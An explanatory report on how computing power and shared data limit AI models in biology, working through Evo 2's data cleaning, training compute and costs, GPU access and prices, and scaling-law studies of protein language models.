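# Computing power and shared data as limits on AI in biology, and how access to them could be coordinated

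## What a biological AI model is and what it takes to build one

A biological AI model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, molecular structures or measurements of cells. Researchers use these models to predict things that would take a long time to measure, like the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation, and to propose new molecules for a laboratory to test. Building one takes a large amount of data and enough computing power to process it. Most research groups don't own enough of either to build the largest models.

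Nobody knows the underlying rules for most of biology, as the US National Academies point out in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), so a model has to learn patterns from very many examples. A chess or Go program, by contrast, can improve without any outside examples because its programmers know the rules completely.

### The main kinds of model

Most of the large models are trained to fill in blanks. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The training software hides some of the letters, the model predicts them from the rest, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the error. The software repeats this across millions of sequences. Some models predict the next letter instead, which makes them better at writing new sequences.

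Predicting a hidden letter requires no annotation, because the letter itself is the answer. This suits biology well, since most of its data are unlabelled. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, put the supply of unlabelled DNA, protein and cell data in the hundreds of millions of items. Labelled data, in which each item carries a measured property such as how well a mutated protein works, are scarce, unevenly spread and take a lot of work to produce.

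| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein language model | A protein's amino-acid sequence | A numerical summary of the protein, a score for how plausible a mutation is, or a new sequence | ESM-2, ProGen2 |
| Structure predictor | A protein's sequence, often with related sequences | The position of each atom in three dimensions | AlphaFold, ESMFold2 |
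| Genome model | A stretch of DNA | Scores for mutations, predicted gene activity, or new DNA | Evo 2, AlphaGenome |
| Cell model | A list of genes and how active each one is in a cell | A summary of the cell's state, or its predicted response to a drug or a deleted gene | Geneformer, scGPT, State |

The numerical summary in the table, known as an embedding, is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Proteins with similar structure or function get similar lists even when their sequences differ, so other laboratories with small labelled datasets can feed the embeddings into a very simple statistical model and get decent predictions.

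The input data also limits what a model can do. ESM-2 reads only amino acids, so it cannot score a change in a single letter of DNA. For cell models, sequencing destroys the cell, so no dataset contains the same cell before and after a drug. Developers have to compare separate groups of treated and untreated cells and let the model infer the change. AlphaFold had better training data. It learned from sequences paired with measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that, according to Cai and colleagues, has grown from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000.

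### One model from measurement to use

Evo 2 is a good example of how such a model is built, because its developers published nearly every step. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities and released it in February 2025. It is a foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt to many tasks.

The work began long before Arc was involved, when laboratories around the world extracted DNA from organisms and sequenced it, often with public grants and for reasons unrelated to AI. They put the results into repositories, which are maintained stores of research data. A repository needs storage, computers and expert staff for decades, and in the United States the federal government largely pays for the national ones. The National Academies note that private companies have no duty to deposit data they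 paid for themselves, so what reaches the public repositories depends heavily on who funded the experiment.

The next step is to clean the data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how Arc's team did this for eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi. The team downloaded nearly all the available eukaryotic reference genomes from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, a total of 16,704 genomes and an estimated 10.7 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA). They grouped genomes that were about 99% identical, kept one from each group, and then removed short fragments and stretches with too many unreadable letters. This left 15,032 genomes and 6.98 trillion nucleotides, a reduction of a tenth in genomes and about a third in nucleotides.

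Even then the data needed more work. Most of a eukaryotic genome lies outside genes, and a model trained on long stretches of raw genome did poorly on later tasks. The team therefore increased the share of genes and the DNA around them, and gave the model's errors on repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight. With bacteria and other sources added, the final dataset contained 8.8 trillion letters. Skilled labour is the main resource at this stage, and the developer usually pays for it.

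Training is where the large computers come in. The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives a rule of thumb for models of this type (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps public records of AI models):

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples × passes through the data

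The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training example. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out the correction afterwards takes about four more operations. For Evo 2, the examples are tokens, the units that a model reads, and one token is one letter of DNA. The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, including repeats. Multiplying these two numbers by 6 gives about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which matches the figure that Brixi and colleagues report.

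A comparison in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* helps show how much computation it took to train Evo 2. Frontier is a $600 million US government supercomputer that ran at 1.1 quintillion operations a second in its record test in 2022. If all 8 billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about four years to match one second of Frontier's work, and roughly nine million years to train Evo 2. At its record speed, Frontier would do the same number of operations as the training in about 24 days. This compares only the number of operations, since AI training uses less precise and faster arithmetic than the record test does.

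Frontier is an example of high-performance computing (HPC), in which many processors, joined by fast networks and storage, work on one job. It has more than 9,400 nodes, each a computer in its own right, connected by more than 90 miles of cable. Most of its speed comes from GPUs, processors first designed to draw images for computer games. Drawing an image means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, and training an AI model is much the same kind of work.

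Arc's team trained the largest Evo 2 on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in a commercial cloud rather than on Frontier, and the run took several months, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). If "several" means three, a laboratory with one such GPU would have needed about 500 years. NVIDIA gave the scientists access to the machines through the partnership. Other developers pay a cloud company, buy their own processors or apply for an allocation, which is a grant of time on a shared machine.

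Releasing a model costs little by comparison. Arc published Evo 2 with open weights, so anyone can download the learned parameters and run the model. It also released the training code and dataset. The largest version and its software take up about 110 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that by March 2026 users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one hosting site alone, and the dataset more than 48,000 times.

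Other people can then build on the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Arc fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of genomes of bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria), and 16 of the 285 designs it tested worked in the laboratory. These genomes are so small that even thousands of them amount to a tiny fraction of the original training data. The labelled data or the laboratory testing is often the expensive part, and the group that wants the specialised model usually has to pay for it.

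Running a finished model is called inference. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Support Matrix for Evo 2 NIM* lists two H100 GPUs as enough for the largest version, about a thousandth of the number used in training. The 7-billion-parameter version runs on a single workstation card. But many biology laboratories don't have two H100s, and Arc says that Evo 2 takes significant computing resources to run. Users normally pay for inference, but Arc also offers a simple web tool, and one outside team has compressed Evo 2 into a version for studying how DNA folds that needs 500 times less time and memory.

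### The field, and who needs a large computer

Evo 2 is not very typical of AI models in biology. In February 2026 Epoch AI completed a database of 1,196 such models released since September 2024, drawn from a search that found some 34,000 papers. Most of the models are small by current standards, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Nearly half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, the compounds that make up most ordinary drugs. Another 13% are for designing genetic changes. Universities built most of the models, although companies are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable.

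Language models did most of the sorting behind these proportions, and researchers reviewed only the 72 notable entries in full. The categories come from an index of biosecurity risk, so they lean towards design tools and don't include a separate one for cell models. The database also includes general chatbots such as GPT-5.2, which are not strictly biological AI models, and can include little of what drug companies build in-house. It is best read as a survey of published work, mostly on design.

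The most useful figure in it for thinking about computing power is the number of models fine-tuned from somebody else's model, which is 253, or about one in five. ESM-2 is the base for 58 of them, and ProtBERT, the next most common base, for 15. An older, separate Epoch AI list records a base model for 60 of its 368 entries, or 16%, so the share does not look like the result of one unusual search. The count may understate reuse, because a group that feeds ready-made embeddings into its own small model has not fine-tuned anything and might not be included.

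Only a few organisations need thousands of GPUs for months, to train base models. Hundreds of other groups need only a handful of GPUs, if someone has published a suitable base model. Many groups that train a model from scratch don't need much computing power either. DNABERT, an early model of human DNA, took about 25 days to train on eight gaming-grade GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that this training used roughly 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and Evo 2 took about 20,000 times as much.

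Developers of base models can use more computing power in training so that their users need less. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit biomedical research organisation, released a protein language model called ESMC and a structure predictor built on it, ESMFold2. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, lists the full model of 6 billion parameters and two smaller versions with 300 and 600 million, which Biohub deliberately trained for longer than is efficient at that size. The longer training wastes some of Biohub's computing power once, but gives laboratories better small models to run on their own machines. Biohub also published 1.1 billion predicted structures. A biologist who finds the right protein among them need not run a model, though the predictions still need checking, as the computational biologist Christine Orengo told Scientific American.

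Reusing a base model has drawbacks. Whoever trains it decides which species and kinds of measurement to include, and every model built on it inherits the gaps. Fine-tuning also requires the weights, and Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of the models in its database. That is probably an undercount, because Epoch AI recorded weights as open only where the paper explicitly said so. A group with a good base model and a few GPUs may still have no labelled data for fine-tuning.

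The National Academies found that many researchers lack the data, computing power and training to build or use these models. Funders can relieve a shortage of processors by buying more, but more processors would not help a field that lacks measurements. Computing time and data also differ in how they can be shared. Only one group can use a given hour on a GPU, while thousands can use the same dataset at once, so the reason for withholding data has to be something other than scarcity, such as privacy or safety.

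The two questions to settle are whether computing power or data is the scarce resource in each part of biology, and who should get access to it and on what terms.

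## How much computing power biological models use, and who has it

Developers often write the rule of thumb for training compute in a shorter form, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats:

C = 6ND

With a few more assumptions, C can be converted into training time in days and cost in dollars, which makes it easier to see who can afford to train a large biological model.

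### From the formula to a bill

Of the six operations per parameter, two go into the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four into the correction. To work out the correction, the software goes backwards through the model's layers. At each layer it calculates how much every parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust that parameter, and how much every incoming number contributed, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The adjustment itself adds little computation, because the software makes it only once per batch of data, and a batch for the largest Evo 2 was 16.8 million letters of DNA.

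For that model, the formula gave about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, which describes Evo 2's design, take 1,000 trillion operations a second as the full speed of an H100. Large jobs don't reach full speed, since the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The share of full speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic is the utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable guess. On the 2,048 GPUs that Arc used, this gives:

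2,048 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 8.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> ≈ 2.7 million seconds, or about 32 days

That is about 1.56 million GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 among 36 advertised rates. The run would cost $4.3 million at the first price and $5.5 million at the second.

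But Arc Institute reported that training took several months, not 32 days. The table shows how much the answer depends on utilisation. The last row assumes that "several" means three and that all the GPUs were reserved throughout.

| Assumption | Days | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation | 32 | 1.56 million | $4.3 million | $5.5 million |
| 34% utilisation | 37 | 1.84 million | $5.0 million | $6.5 million |
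| Three months (about 14% utilisation) | 90 | 4.42 million | $12.1 million | $15.6 million |

The 34% is the best utilisation that Ku and colleagues measured for a model of this size and design, on sequences of about 16,000 letters, and it adds only five days. Training the two smaller versions of Evo 2 took less than 5% as much compute as training the largest, so they don't explain the gap either. Arc's team trained the model in stages and tested it as they lengthened the sequences, and runs on thousands of GPUs often stop when hardware fails. Delays like these probably account for most of the difference, but Arc's announcement doesn't include a breakdown of the time.

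Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost in the high millions of dollars. This is closer to the cost implied by the last row of the table than to the roughly $2 million implied by the first. These are market values, not what Arc paid, because NVIDIA provided the machines.

The price per hour is also uncertain. S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for commodities, has started daily price assessments for GPU rental because rates vary widely with the provider and the contract. Renting 2,048 GPUs on a fast network may cost more per hour than renting the same number singly. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk said in December 2026 that large, well-connected blocks of GPUs were getting more expensive, while blocks below about 5,000 were getting cheaper where network speed mattered little. Musk gave no figures, and his companies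 are a large buyer in this market.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is more accurate for some models than for others. It counts the work of multiplying inputs by parameters but leaves out the work of relating one position in a sequence to another. Most language models are Transformers, which relate positions through attention, comparing each token with all the earlier ones. If the sequence doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples.

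Attention adds very little computation on short sequences. In a Transformer with Evo 2's dimensions (50 layers, each handling 8,192 numbers per token), it would add about 1% to the 6ND figure for sequences of 1,024 letters, about 8% for 8,192 letters, and more than ten times the 6ND figure for a million letters.

Evo 2 uses attention in only a few of its layers. The others use convolutions, which slide a filter along the sequence and combine the letters under it. Some filters cover 7 letters, some 128, and some the entire sequence. The model generates the longest filters from a small set of numbers, so its parameter count is a poor guide to the computation they require. That computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the sequence, which is why Arc could use sequences of a million letters. Ku and colleagues counted the actual operations, since most approximations are inaccurate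 at such lengths. They found that a model of this design and size trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a well-optimised Transformer.

The error over the whole run can't be very large, because Arc's team used long sequences for only 600 billion of the 9.3 trillion tokens. Even if every layer had used attention, the work the formula leaves out would have added about a third to the total. So the formula's error doesn't explain why the run took several months rather than 32 days. Arc's team also ran some layers in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does faster than the reference speed above, and neither the formula nor Brixi and colleagues' published estimate accounts for this.

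N can be misleading too. NVIDIA's *Efficient MoE Training for Biological Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to train "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them, such as two out of eight. For these models, N should include only the parameters that each token passes through. DeepSeek V3, a general language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so using the total would make the estimate of its training compute about 18 times too high. If this design becomes common in biology, anyone estimating compute from a model's advertised size will more often have to check how many parameters it uses per token.

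Better software can also reduce computing costs without changing the FLOP count. NVIDIA's method processed up to 2.21 times as much data per second as a standard implementation on the same eight GPUs.

### The largest runs and how fast they have grown

Estimates of training compute in Epoch AI's 2026 database range from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a ten-million-fold difference. The smallest training run would take an H100 about four minutes at 40% utilisation. Only a small subset of the models have an estimate, partly because biologists use too many different designs for a single formula to fit them all.

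The table compares some of the largest training runs for biological models with that of Llama 3.1, a general language model that Meta released in 2024. The figures for EDEN come from its developers, and the others come from Brixi and colleagues.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA from all branches of life | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
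| EDEN | DNA from environmental samples | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 | Mostly text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The compute figure for ESM3 is more than twice what 6ND gives for 771 billion tokens, probably because the model was trained on its data more than once, and D has to count every pass. Llama 3.1 took 16 times as much compute as Evo 2, and general models have grown since. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as the largest runs in AI.

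EDEN appears to be the largest biological training run announced in 2026. Basecamp Research, a company that collects DNA from natural environments, announced it in January and trained it on 1,008 GPUs of the same generation as the H100. At 40% utilisation the run would have taken about 56 days. The parameter and token counts in the table come from *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which describes the training method. With those counts, 6ND is 1.63 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a sixth below the company's figure. EDEN is a Transformer, so attention might account for some of the difference.

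The developers of EDEN and Evo 2 disagree about which design uses computing power best. Ku and colleagues trained several models of 7 billion parameters on the same 400 billion letters of DNA and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position. Random guessing among DNA's four letters would score 4. The Transformer, which uses attention throughout, scored 3.09, and the best mix of attention and convolutions scored 2.83. EDEN's developers also compared the two approaches and found that the Transformer improved more as the models grew. The teams tested the designs on different kinds of DNA data, so both could be right.

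A separate Epoch AI study examined how quickly training compute has grown. It began with 361 biological models, of which 163 had compute estimates. These were 66 language models for proteins or DNA and 97 specialised models such as AlphaFold. To follow the largest training runs, Epoch AI kept only the models that ranked among the top four of their kind by training compute when they were released. This left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. Epoch AI then fitted a trend line to each group, allowing its slope to change once.

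Growth in compute has slowed for both language models and specialised models. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced the expanded dataset in 2025, describe rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and slower growth afterwards. For language models, growth slowed in May 2021, and the compute used in the largest runs has since grown by a factor of 3.7 a year. For specialised models, it slowed in May 2022 and has since been a factor of 2.2 a year. The top language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones.

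With so few models, the growth rates are very uncertain. The interval for language models runs from 2.0 to 6.0 times a year, or from 8-fold to more than 200-fold growth over three years. For specialised models it runs from 1.1 to 7.4 times a year. When Epoch AI used the top ten models instead of the top four, the order reversed, with language models growing 2.7 times a year and specialised models 4.3 times. The slowdown is also uncertain, because a straight line fitted better than a bend in some of the resampled datasets Epoch AI used as a check. Epoch AI's coverage of models from before 2020 was patchy, but it argues that gaps in the data didn't cause the slowdown, since people tend to notice very expensive models.

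The two largest runs since then fit a slowdown better than steady growth. If the computing power used by the largest run had kept growing 3.7 times a year after Evo 2 came out in February 2025, it would have reached about 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in January 2026. EDEN used about a quarter of that. This is only one comparison, though, and drug companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

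### When running a model takes more than training it

A developer trains a model once, but users may run it for years. A prediction takes about 2N FLOP per token, because it needs only the first two of the six operations. Total computation for inference therefore exceeds that for training once users have put more than three times as many tokens through the model as the developer did. For the largest Evo 2, that would be about 28 trillion letters, or some 9,000 human genomes.

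Small specialised models reach this point much sooner. Suppose a chemist trains a model on a million molecules, going through the data ten times. After 30 million predictions, running the model has used more compute than training it did. Some drug screens cover billions of molecules.

*Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Sinclair, Meigooni and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such screens. One team screened 1.6 billion compounds in under a day on 26,000 GPUs. A full day on that many GPUs is 624,000 GPU-hours, or 40% of the 1.56 million in the first estimate for Evo 2. Another team screened 22 billion compounds in 40 minutes on 256 nodes of Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Each node has six GPUs, so this took only about 1,000 GPU-hours. Per compound, the first screen used up to 8,000 times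 as much GPU time as the second. The two screens used different chips and calculations, but the GPU time a screen needs clearly depends on the method as well as on the number of molecules.

Designing new molecules takes a lot of inference too, because software has to check each candidate in several ways. Sinclair and colleagues built a system of AI agents to design binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target. One agent generates binders, others predict their structures and simulate how the atoms move, and a general language model with 120 billion parameters uses the results to choose the next step. For an enzyme called NMNAT-2, the team processed 97,066 binders. For an easier target, a dust-mite allergen, more than half of 787 candidates had better calculated binding strength than binders designed by people, though they might do worse in a test tube.

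Brixi and colleagues used a similar approach to design DNA that a cell would keep open in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 generated 30 or more alternatives for each stretch of 128 letters, two other models scored them, and the search continued from the best two. The team therefore generated at least 30 letters for every letter in the final design. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in Nature, reports that experiments confirmed patterns designed in this way.

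### Who has the machines

Universities publish most biological AI models, while companies publish more of the ones that Epoch AI classes as notable. This is partly because the notable models include general chatbots, which few universities could afford to train. But companies also built two of the three biological models with the largest training runs in the table above, EDEN (Basecamp Research) and ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale). NVIDIA supplied the machines for the third, Evo 2, although many of its scientists came from Stanford and other universities.

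Most of the models in Epoch AI's database came from the United States and China, and the US share is higher among notable models. Scientists can work with better-equipped partners abroad, and about 29% of the models with known developers came from organisations in more than one country.

A university laboratory with eight H100s would need about 22 years to train the largest Evo 2 model at 40% utilisation. DNABERT, a much smaller model, took roughly 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. At the same utilisation, that is about three days on one H100 and would cost around $190 at the October price. Universities can easily afford to train models of this size, but they fall behind companies when the work requires a very large base model or billions of predictions.

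Groups that rent GPUs also face rising prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the price of renting an H100 rose 35% between January and the autumn of 2026. A fixed grant that paid for 100 hours in January would have paid for only 74 by autumn. Rents for one type of workstation GPU rose about 65%, which affects laboratories that only run finished models. Biologists are competing with general AI developers for the same chips. According to IBTimes UK, Musk publicly asked in December to rent GPUs so that his companies could run their chatbot Grok on them and keep more of their own machines for training.

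Some organisations avoid the rental market by owning a cluster, a large group of connected GPUs. Biohub, the nonprofit that released ESMC, trains large models and gives them away. In October 2026 it announced a $1.8 billion programme with the US government and several companies (Biohub, *Open data for predictive AI models of biology*, 2026). The US Department of Energy will contribute more than $500 million over five years for laboratory measurement, modelling and computation. The $1.8 billion also covers existing data and new measuring technology, so it is a poor guide to how many GPUs biologists will get.

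Bristol Myers Squibb, a large American drug company, has had its own NVIDIA cluster for about three years and is now adding a second. IT-Online reports that the new cluster consists of eight NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 systems with 72 GPUs each, or 576 in total. That is just over a quarter of the number Arc used for Evo 2, but the chips are two generations newer. IT-Online calls the new cluster the most powerful AI cluster in the life sciences, but doesn't compare it with those of other drug companies.

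The company needs more GPUs for inference and training. Erin Davis, a vice-president there, said the first cluster was "saturated" with very large-scale predictions about large molecules and work on the company's own foundation models. Its chemists use predictions to decide which molecules are worth making, so every new project adds to the demand. Some staff had trouble using the first cluster, because past mergers had left restrictions at particular sites and the system required a lot of computing expertise. The company plans to join the two clusters, open them to all its sites and let scientists request predictions in plain English. Davis said no scientist at the company would have to wait or face a limit. University researchers who want a machine of this size usually have to apply for time on a public one.

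## Whether more computing power or more data improves the models

A laboratory that gets more GPU time can train a larger model, train for longer, or both. How much it gains depends on how much data it has and what it wants the model to do.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers track a language model's progress by its loss on sequences they held back from training. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a loss of 2.4 means that a protein model is in effect choosing among about 11 amino acids at each position. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss of a run nobody has done yet. The usual form is

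L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training data increases. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because sequences are partly unpredictable.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted this formula to models of English text and got A = 521, B = 1,488, E = 1.87 and about 0.353 for both exponents. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the first term by a bit more than half, so each improvement is smaller than the last and takes far more computing power.

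The constants would be different for proteins, but the ones for English show well enough why it matters how computing power is split between model size and data. Suppose a laboratory has 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP available, which is about $2,300 of H100 time at the October price and 40% utilisation.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 625 billion | 2.49 |
| 3.2 billion | 62.5 billion | 2.33 |
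| 32 billion | 6.25 billion | 2.49 |

All three runs use the same amount of compute. A balanced run could reach a loss of 2.49 with less than a fifth of it, so the two unbalanced runs waste most of their compute. For English text, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and a laboratory with ten times the money should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large.

### When the unique data run out

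This version of the formula assumes that every token is new, but protein developers often have to reuse data. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESM-2 was trained on 45 passes through a dataset of about 20 billion amino acids.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to find out what a repeat is worth. They found that a token loses a little of its value each time the model reads it again, and they replaced D with an effective amount of data, D′:

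D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e<sup>−R/15.4</sup>)

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The table applies the formula to a dataset of 20 billion tokens, the same size as ESM-2's.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth this many fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| 4 | 80 billion | 75 billion |
| 16 | 320 billion | 212 billion |
| 45 | 900 billion | 310 billion |
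| 100 | 2 trillion | 327 billion |

The first few repeats are nearly as good as new data. In one of the team's tests, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. But going from 45 passes to 100 would more than double the computation required while adding the equivalent of 17 billion fresh tokens. No number of passes could be equivalent to more than 328 billion fresh tokens.

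The 15.4 comes from English text, and the formula leaves out the harm that repeats sometimes do. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, including some with 44 passes. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained protein models with 3 billion parameters on 15 billion amino acids, repeating the data up to 13 times. The model that filled in hidden amino acids overfitted, meaning it memorised the training proteins and got worse at unfamiliar ones, while the model that predicted the next amino acid gained less and less. They attribute the overfitting to the first model seeing the amino acids on both sides of a blank, which makes memorising easier.

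This may not apply to every kind of blank-filling. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the same effective-data formula to diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. These diffusion models got more out of scarce data than next-word models did.

Cheng's team got rid of the overfitting by adding more varied proteins, mostly from metagenomic data, which is DNA sequenced straight from places like soil, seawater and the gut. The new dataset had 939 million sequences and 194 billion amino acids, about ten times as many as ESM-2's. Loss on unfamiliar proteins fell significantly. According to a footnote, the extra sequences did not affect results on downstream tasks, the practical jobs people want a model for, so the lower loss may not have been much use to a biologist.

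### Two answers for proteins

In 2024 two teams studied how best to split compute between model size and training data for protein models, and reached nearly opposite answers. Cheng and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters, each on a single pass through its data. The table gives each team's advice to a developer whose compute grows tenfold.

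| Study | Kind of training | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues (English) | Next word | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | Next letter | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hidden letters | 6 times | 1.7 times |
| Serrano and colleagues | Hidden letters | 1.9 times | 5.1 times |

Serrano's team also found that all its models stopped improving at a loss of about 2.4, whatever their size. The team then trained a model with 35 million parameters for one hour on one H100. Its perplexity on new proteins was 11.43, compared with a published 10.98 for the version of ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters. The two figures are hard to compare because the ESM-2 figure comes from another group's test set, but if the comparison is fair, most of the compute in large protein models is wasted.

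There are other reasons to doubt Serrano's scaling results. One fit gives a negative quantity of data. Another gives 50.6 billion parameters as the best model size for a budget of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which would leave enough compute to train on about a thousand proteins. Cheng's models also reached losses well below the supposed floor. Their fitted curve for hidden-letter models gives a loss of 2.47 at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and 1.96 at 10<sup>21</sup>. The two studies used different held-out proteins, but the floor probably has more to do with how Serrano's team trained its models than with proteins.

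Cheng and colleagues tested their advice by training a model with 10.7 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, using the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which was trained on a trillion. The new model did slightly better on seven of eight tasks. For example, it scored 0.72 against 0.69 at sorting proteins by fold, while the two tied at 0.91 on predicting which amino acids touch. The new model also had more varied training data, so its size may not explain the improvement. When the team used the same compute to train a model of 2.8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the new data, its perplexity on unfamiliar proteins was 10.33, slightly worse than the larger model's 10.21. Most laboratories would be better off with the smaller model, which takes about a quarter of the compute to run.

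Even on Cheng's more optimistic curves, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 7.5% for hidden-letter models and 6% for next-letter models. Later work suggests that part of the problem is the alphabet used to represent proteins. In *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026) rewrote proteins in 4,096 symbols, each of which carries information about an amino acid's surroundings as well as its identity. Ten times the compute then lowered the loss by 8.4%, compared with 4.5% for a model that read ordinary amino acids. However, the team made the new symbols with ESM-2, so their model also benefited from ESM-2's earlier training. The comparison can't separate that benefit from the effect of a larger alphabet.

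### Fourteen years of protein sequences

A model with a lower loss may be no better at predicting what most biologists want to know, such as which mutation will stop an enzyme from working. Even for ordinary language models, a review of 46 tasks found that performance improved predictably with scale on only 39% of them.

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested whether training on more sequences improves a protein language model. They used 14 versions of a model called AMPLIFY, which had the same design and training method but learned from different yearly snapshots of UniRef100, a public collection of protein sequences. The collection grew from 12 million sequences in 2011 to 391 million in 2024.

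Spinner and colleagues tested the models on 213 datasets from ProteinGym, a collection of experiments in which laboratories made many mutants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. They first gave the models no measurements and scored each mutant by the probability that a model assigned to it. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measurements, which is 1 if both put the mutants in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

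The results rose and fell from year to year, and the best year's model averaged 0.38. Between 2018 and 2021, performance fell while UniRef100 nearly doubled in size. Later snapshots generally gave better predictions for proteins with many known relatives but worse ones for proteins with few. Predictions of how a mutation affects the growth or survival of a whole organism improved most steadily. Predictions of other properties, such as stability and binding, showed no clear trend.

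One likely reason is that many of the new sequences resemble old ones. UniRef50, a version of the collection that keeps one representative from each group of similar proteins, had 31 entries for every 100 in UniRef100 in 2011, but only 16 by 2024. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached data saturation, since the results still depend on which sequences go in. But each model had only about 120 million parameters and a single training run, so some of the variation in the results could be luck. The results also fit the view that more sequences of the same kind add little, and that only different ones would help.

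Laboratory measurements seemed to help much more. Spinner and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the models' embeddings and some of the laboratory results for each protein. The average correlation rose to 0.52 with 10% of the results and to about 0.675 with 80%.

These two figures overstate the predictor's performance because the mutants were split at random into training and test sets, which causes data leakage. The amino acid at any position in a protein can change to 19 others, and a random split puts some of the mutants at a position in the training set and others in the test set. The predictor can then learn that changes at position 70, for example, are usually harmful and apply this to the test mutants there, without capturing why the changes are harmful.

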